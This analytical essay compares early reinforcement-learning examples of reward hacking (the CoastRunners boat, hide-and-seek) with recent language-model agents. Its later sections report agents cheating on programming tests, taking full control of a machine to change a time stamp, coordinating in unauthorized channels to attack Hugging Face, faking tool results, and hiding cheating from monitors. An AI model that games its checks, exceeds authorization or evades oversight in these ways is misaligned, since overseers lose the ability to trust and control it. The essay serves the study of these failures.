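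Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the claim a mathematical form. In an environment that the agent can observe completely, most reward functions have a best policy that keeps the agent alive and its options open. For example, an agent has to choose between two doors. One leads to a single outcome, and the other to a hall from which the agent can reach any of three other outcomes. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes, and in 18 of them the best outcome is beyond the hall. So for three-quarters of the rankings the agent should enter the hall, even though the hall itself is worth nothing.

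Real agents don't observe everything or choose perfectly, so Turner extended the result to a wide range of imperfect decision-makers. They only have to be retargetable, which roughly means that changing their objective can redirect them to a different outcome.

This claim covers far more objectives than the hide-and-seek experiment, which tested one main objective and a few variants. But "most" here means most of all possible reward functions, and designers don't pick theirs at random. They can also train against power-seeking. Carlsmith considers an AI that, against its designers' wishes, plans strategically to send a grid's electricity to only one town, but never considers plans that involve gaining power. He suggests that ordinary training might produce such systems, since it will presumably select strongly against any power-seeking that people can see.

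Hendrycks and colleagues expect power-seeking to emerge "sometimes" if nobody counteracts it, and more often in systems with ambitious goals and little supervision. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that studies of present-day systems have shown harmful actions but no durable goal of escaping human control in deployed models.

### How many runs went well?

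Collections of failures don't show how often training goes wrong, because nobody submits the agents that learned the intended task. Krakovna's fifty examples could have come from a thousand training projects, a failure rate of one in twenty, or from a million, a rate of one in twenty thousand. Such collections could also understate the number of failures, because designers fix many loopholes without telling anyone and can't report the ones they never notice.

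*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025), makes a similar complaint about research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't share. It reviews this research and compares it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such a combination would turn up by chance. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded his sessions with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs.

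Summerfield and colleagues found the same weaknesses in the work on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and exaggerated interpretation. For instance, people often repeat that GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him by claiming to be blind. They seldom add that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

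They mention neither the boat nor hide-and-seek, so their criticism applies to these examples only indirectly. They accept that specification gaming happens and cite a large literature on it as one reason to think that scheming is possible in principle.

By their standards, the boat example is a weak study. OpenAI didn't report the number of runs, and its human players weren't a proper control, which would have been the same algorithm trained on a reward for finishing. The hide-and-seek study is stronger because it had three training runs, measurements of how the agents used objects, and versions with different arenas. Baker and colleagues called their results "a proof of concept", which is a fair description.

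One defence of anecdotes is that a single case is enough when the concern is the worst case. Summerfield and colleagues reply with the example of a tennis player who calls a serve out when it was in. She may be a cheat or may have made a mistake, and only a repeated pattern can show which. That is right for judging a player's character, but the main claim about the boat is that the game's score was a bad measure of racing. If one boat earned more by looping than any boat could by racing, the score was flawed, however rarely other agents would discover the loop. Their criticism therefore applies to people who use the boat to show what AI systems tend to do, but mostly not to those who use it to show that a reward can be wrong.

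### Did the boat cheat?

Many descriptions of these experiments suggest that the agents had intentions. Meigs, in *When Artificial Intelligence Goes Nuts*, wrote that since the game didn't require crossing the finish line, the agent "didn't bother with that nicety." The wording implies that the agent knew what the finish line was for and decided to ignore it. As far as OpenAI's post shows, nothing in the agent's reward made the line important.

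Rudner and Toner were more careful in their briefing for policymakers. They put the verb "game" in quotation marks and wrote only that the behaviour can look like cheating. The original researchers weren't always so cautious. Baker and colleagues wrote that the hiders "intentionally modify their environment", although what they measured was how far the boxes moved and how many ended up locked.

Describing the boat as cheating affects what people conclude from the example. Cheating means knowingly breaking a rule, and the boat broke none of the game's rules. A reader who thinks it cheated may look for ways to make AI more honest, when the fix was to train the boat on a different score. The word also makes it easier to treat the boat as evidence for the argument about power, because a sly boat seems like an early version of a sly superintelligence.

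Summerfield and colleagues use the case of Nim, a chimpanzee taught to sign, to show that apparent language use can have a duller explanation. Nim's longest "sentence" had sixteen signs, nearly all of them repeated requests for an orange. Terrace suspected that the apes had learned that a flurry of signs brought food or tickles sooner, which Summerfield and colleagues describe as very similar to reward hacking. In their account, reward hacking is the mundane explanation that excited observers overlooked, almost the opposite of its role in stories about cunning machines.

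Describing agents as if they had intentions is often the shortest way to predict correctly what they will do. Someone who hears that the hiders lock ramps "to keep the seekers out" can guess what they will try to do with an extra ramp. Summerfield and colleagues concede that such language is hard to avoid and may be reasonable, but they ask researchers to show that the stronger words fit. To call something deception, for example, a researcher should show that the system privately represents the truth while giving somebody false information. The harm doesn't depend on whether these words fit. A real boat on fire would be just as dangerous if nobody aboard had meant to cheat, and Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that power-seeking requires no lust for power.

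### Did the boat want points?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that deep RL agents will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and above all else, though even careful writers often say that an RL agent "wants" reward. Turner also argues that reward is usually a poor description of how good an outcome is. Reward changes the network, or, as he puts it, "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent." If a designer rewards a robot for picking up trash, training strengthens whatever computations led it to notice trash, approach it and put it away. The resulting robot may pursue trash rather than reward.

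His argument is about deep RL, but it also applies to the boat. Once training stops, a standard network just turns each image of the game into an action. If OpenAI had then set every target's value to zero, an agent that cared about points themselves would have had a reason to stop, but the boat would presumably have kept circling, at least as long as the screen looked much the same.

If Turner is right, the boat is still good evidence that a bad reward produces bad behaviour, so it still supports the argument about specification. It is weaker evidence that a future system will pursue its reward by any available means, for instance by taking over the computer that calculates it. That conclusion would need a separate argument that training produces systems that represent reward and aim for it.

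Critics replied that some systems come much closer to doing that. AlphaZero, the successor to DeepMind's Go program, looks ahead through possible moves and favours those it predicts will lead to a win. An agent that planned this way with an accurate model of CoastRunners might leave the lagoon as soon as the points stopped, and might find ways to get points that it had never tried in training. The boat example doesn't show which kind of system future AI will resemble. OpenAI didn't name the algorithm it used to train the boat, and many standard ones don't plan ahead.

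### Would ordinary testing catch the problem?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) raise a more practical objection to the paperclip maximizer scenario, in which an AI given the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to do it. They call this risk "speculative" because it rests on uncertain assumptions that research could help to check. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species, and argue that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

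Part of their case is that organizations don't hand important decisions to an untested system. The system has to work reliably on less critical tasks first, and a system that takes its instructions too literally will fail at those. The boat fits this account well, because OpenAI noticed in an internal test on a game that the agent didn't race, and nobody got hurt.

Hide-and-seek fits less well. Someone who inspected the agents after 300 million games would have seen four sensible strategies and no surfing. Similarly, in the traffic simulation that Pan and colleagues studied, only the larger networks left cars waiting on the ramp. A system can pass its early tests and start gaming its objective after more training or an upgrade. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a sensible organization repeats the tests after every change. In a later article, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*,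 they also recommend resilience, meaning institutions that can adapt quickly to effects nobody predicted.

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to *AI as Normal Technology*, disputes the claim that keeping control of AI needs no technical breakthroughs. The robot gripper that fooled its judges in 2017 gives one reason to doubt that claim, since repeating a test doesn't help if the test itself is wrong.

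## Did the demonstrations predict how language-model agents behave?

None of the three OpenAI projects included a forecast about language models, but someone who took them seriously in 2019 would have expected later agents to game an imperfect score if training rewarded it. They would also have expected some exploits to appear only after a lot of training, when the people watching thought the behaviour had settled, and that agents sharing an environment might work together in ways nobody planned.

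A language-model agent is a language model whose output can include commands. Software runs the commands, returns the results to the model and lets it continue, sometimes for days. Developers train these agents with RL on tasks that a program can grade, for example by running tests on code the agent has written. Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act, which the boat agent did not do.

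### Gaming the score

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* in June 2025. In one experiment, it changed the wording of a programming task and counted how often the model cheated. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprinted the results. The institute has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI.

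| Addition to the prompt | Reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to solve the task the way its designer probably meant | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A claim that the code would help Alzheimer's research, with a request to avoid shortcuts | 70% |

All five figures are multiples of 5 percent, so METR may have run each version only 20 times. In that case, 80 percent and 70 percent differ by only two runs, which is too few to conclude that asking for the intended method makes cheating worse. The table does show that asking the model not to cheat made little difference. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary work, because the model was already cheating most of the time before METR added anything to the prompt.

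A year later, cheating made one of METR's measurements unusable. METR's main measure of ability is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallowed as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

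The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Leave out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours, beyond the range METR considers reliable |

An invented example shows how the same runs can give such different answers. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 40 percent if METR drops those five tasks, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure is above 50 percent, so tasks of that length are within the model's horizon only if cheating counts as success.

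METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post, which is a reason for some caution, but METR says their review didn't change its conclusions. OpenAI is also unlikely to have wanted to exaggerate the finding about cheating.

So the boat was a good guide here, though its failure was easier to spot. Anyone who watched the video could see that the boat wasn't racing. With a long programming task, somebody has to read the logs to find out whether a high score came from doing the work.

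### Do exploits still turn up late?

Box surfing appeared late in hide-and-seek, when the researchers thought the agents had run out of new strategies. OpenAI found a partial parallel when it reviewed the training of an unreleased research model that later drove a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), complex forms of cheating became more common over one of the training runs behind that model. These were mostly attempts to find hidden files or grading code, inspect system settings, and test the limits of the tools provided.

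In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software package that it could test but not inspect. It found a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original into its submission and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a practice social media site that gave it no way to set the time. OpenAI reports in its technical account of the incident that the agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time directly, and that training rewarded this too. The reward matched the instruction exactly, but nobody could have done the task by the intended route, so this case is closer to the environment exploits in hide-and-seek than to the boat. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks but says the scale of its training makes it difficult to catch them all.

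One of its remedies is to use more graders that check how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and that reward the agent for stopping when a task is broken. The idea is similar to Safety Gym's separate count of unsafe acts and has the same weakness, since somebody has to know what to look for.

The parallel with box surfing is only partial. OpenAI reported that one kind of behaviour became more frequent, whereas the seekers found a new strategy after their opponents locked the ramps. The language-model agents in these runs also had no opposing team, and the closest equivalent is a developer who closes loopholes. Rogero describes how Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some of its agents' actions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the agents tried other commands to get around the block.

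It is less clear that more capable models cheat more often, and Rogero found conflicting evidence. The coding company Cursor reported more reward hacking from more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Results on the ImpossibleBench benchmark showed the same general pattern, except among Anthropic's Claude models, but results on another benchmark, SpecBench, showed the opposite. Earlier work on simulated traffic and on reward models was just as inconclusive. Rogero is more confident that the cheating has become more sophisticated, and the examples support this.

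### Can cheating spread to other conduct?

The boat's network could only steer a boat, so the experiment couldn't have shown whether learning to game one score affects behaviour in other tasks. The hide-and-seek results would have suggested that it doesn't, since training on the game helped the agents little even in other tasks with boxes.

Language models turned out differently. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else changes when a model learns to reward hack during training. In Rogero's summary, learning to cheat drastically increased other unintended behaviour, including deception, disrupting the systems that monitor the model, and sabotaging safety research.

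Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested the model mostly by chatting with it would have missed the problem until the model started doing real work.

A stranger remedy, inoculation prompting, worked better. The developer tells the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. Suppose a model learns to pass a set of tests by writing code that works only on those tests. If the prompt asked for a working program, training has rewarded the model for ignoring its instructions. If the prompt said that any way of passing was fine, training still rewards the code but doesn't reward disobedience, because the model did what it was told.

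That account is plausible, but Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why the method works. Later work has found gaps in the method, and Anthropic's researchers recommended it as one of several layers of defence. It is hard to see how the same result could apply to the boat, which had no instructions to follow or ignore, so permission could not have changed what circling meant. In a language model, the same act can apparently affect later behaviour differently depending on what the model was told beforehand.

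### The agents that found one another

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but on 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in an internal service that other agents were using. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted messages there.

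Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what followed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of those agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

Within hours, the agents had worked out a general way to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days looking for ways to fool that check. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI gives more weight to the explanation that they were looking for solutions online, but it also reports that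 most of the agents already had the correct flag, which makes METR's explanation more convincing.

OpenAI had never enabled the check that the agents were guarding against. Any of them could have submitted its flag and passed, so the attack did not raise their scores, whereas the CoastRunners boat did earn points from its behavior.

Impossible tasks contributed a lot to this behavior. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent), and OpenAI found that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

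This broadly bears out the expectation of unplanned coordination. Hiders learned to fetch separate boxes for the same fort, and OpenAI's language-model agents divided their work much more explicitly. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others introduced personal mailboxes, rules for pausing or vetoing a plan, and digital signatures, after a case of mistaken identity set off an action that nobody had meant to start. The coordination didn't always go smoothly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when none of them replied.

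But hide-and-seek gives a poor explanation of why they cooperated. All the hiders received the same score, so helping a teammate paid. OpenAI's agents had separate tasks, and the scoring gave them nothing for helping each other. Some nevertheless ran experiments that could easily ruin their own attempt, because the results would be useful to the rest. (Not all were so generous. One agent set a trap to gather information about the scorer, decided that it put its own task at too much risk, and removed it minutes before submitting.)

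OpenAI believes the habit came from training its models to delegate work to one another through an official collaboration tool, which they then generalized to channels they weren't supposed to use. In one of the earlier training runs, which OpenAI reviewed, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. If OpenAI's explanation is right, it didn't plan the cooperation but had rewarded something very similar elsewhere. The explanation is OpenAI's alone, because METR's investigators didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training.

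The coordination also developed differently. In hide-and-seek, a new strategy spread because training changed the network over millions of games, and the agents couldn't leave each other notes. The July runs were a test, with no training between messages. Conventions spread in days because an agent that found the board could read about a useful method and copy it immediately.

The transcripts were so long that METR's investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. They found that Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. METR's counts of messages and agents are probably reliable, but its accounts of motive warrant more caution.

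Even people who follow AI risk closely didn't predict the details. One of the three investigators titled an essay about the incident *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

### Understanding the task and cheating anyway

OpenAI itself connected the incident to CoastRunners. Its post about the incident includes an animation of the boat, which it calls "infamous", as an early case of reward hacking, and its technical report links to the 2016 post. Rogero also starts with the boat and ends with the attack on Hugging Face. Neither OpenAI nor Rogero makes a similar connection to hide-and-seek, although unplanned cooperation was central to the incident.

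The comparison with the boat is fair as far as rewards go, because training reinforced whatever scored well in both cases. But it can make the incident sound more familiar than it was. As far as anyone knows, no part of the boat's network represented what a person would want from a boat race. Rogero writes that simple algorithms like this found their exploits "more or less by accident".

The agents in July had instructions to use only the intended weakness in the target software, with a warning that any other approach would fail. Many of them wrote that their actions went beyond their task. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but carried on because it might lead to a solution. Another noted that its instructions didn't cover outside systems and stopped. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had stopped treated this as authorization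 and continued.

A few agents refused. One wrote that the activity on the board was "clearly unethical" and that it would not take part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in.

Better instructions would not have been enough for the ExploitGym agents. They had been told the aim in plain English and could repeat it, but their training had also rewarded them for getting results by other routes. The obvious lesson of the boat, by contrast, was that its reward should have specified finishing as the aim. A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Rogero summarizes, found something similar to the ExploitGym result in a more controlled setting. When the wishes of the user and the grader conflicted, OpenAI's o3 model strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training went on.

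That result also bears on whether RL agents pursue reward or just repeat what reward has reinforced. The boat would presumably have kept circling if the targets had stopped earning points. The July agents developed a theory of how the scorer worked and acted on it for days, although it was wrong. They come much closer to pursuing their score, at least during a test, though this doesn't show that they would do so in all their work.

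The word "cheating" also fits these agents better than it fits the boat, which broke no rule of its game. The agents broke rules they had written down, and some tried to hide it. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained tool results the agents had deliberately faked, although all the examples it saw were small, obvious trials. Greenblatt (2026), a summary of the full investigation, added that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were nearly always targeting the automated scorer.

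The models' stated reasoning is consistent with their actions over many steps, which is much better evidence than a video of the CoastRunners boat going in circles. This still doesn't prove that the models understand a task as a person does, or that their written reasoning is a complete record of what causes their behavior.

### Do the reports overstate the problem?

The July incident happened under unusual conditions. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products, some of the agents were allowed far more reasoning than customers get, and ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks can't be solved by the intended method. OpenAI called the incident "an outlier scenario". It later built a test of how often a model breaks into surrounding systems while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, it found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold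 when the model runs with the software and standing instructions from OpenAI's products.

A hundredfold drop is a good reason not to assume that ordinary users face the same behaviour. In METR's 2025 table, by contrast, asking a model not to cheat barely helped. The two results needn't conflict, since OpenAI changed much more than one sentence and counted only break-ins, not every kind of cheating. But OpenAI was testing its own safeguards after an embarrassing failure, and METR's investigation didn't cover how well those safeguards work. The hundredfold figure is best treated as provisional until someone outside the company repeats the test.

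Some high rates also depend on what counts as cheating. Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to solve programming problems. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working it out in 63 percent of the successful attempts. Retrieving solutions invalidates the benchmark as a measure of skill. But a programmer with a deadline might be happy with a retrieved solution, and OpenAI concedes that people sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut.

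There is less evidence from everyday use. The research group Transluce examined real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. It found high rates of both, but judged the behavior severe in just under 2 percent of sessions. That rate is far below those from difficult tests, but it still amounts to many sessions because the tools are so widely used.

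There are some signs that newer models reward hack less, but the evidence is mixed. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a small independent test using adapted versions of earlier scenarios, found that Claude Opus 4 reward hacked less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is older still, also did it less than 3.7, so the decline wasn't steady. The test also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its judge. GPT-5.6 Sol's record rate in 2026 is evidence against a decline. Rogero also cites a benchmark on which models that behaved well on standard tasks could start cheating again on harder versions, so a low rate on an easy test may not hold on harder ones.

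A falling rate could also be a bad sign. Bowen Baker, who led the hide-and-seek work, was first author of a 2025 OpenAI study of models that wrote things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning during training. Penalizing a model for such thoughts could teach it to stop writing them down but keep cheating. METR was therefore somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection, and outsiders can't rule that out without deep access to a company's internal systems.
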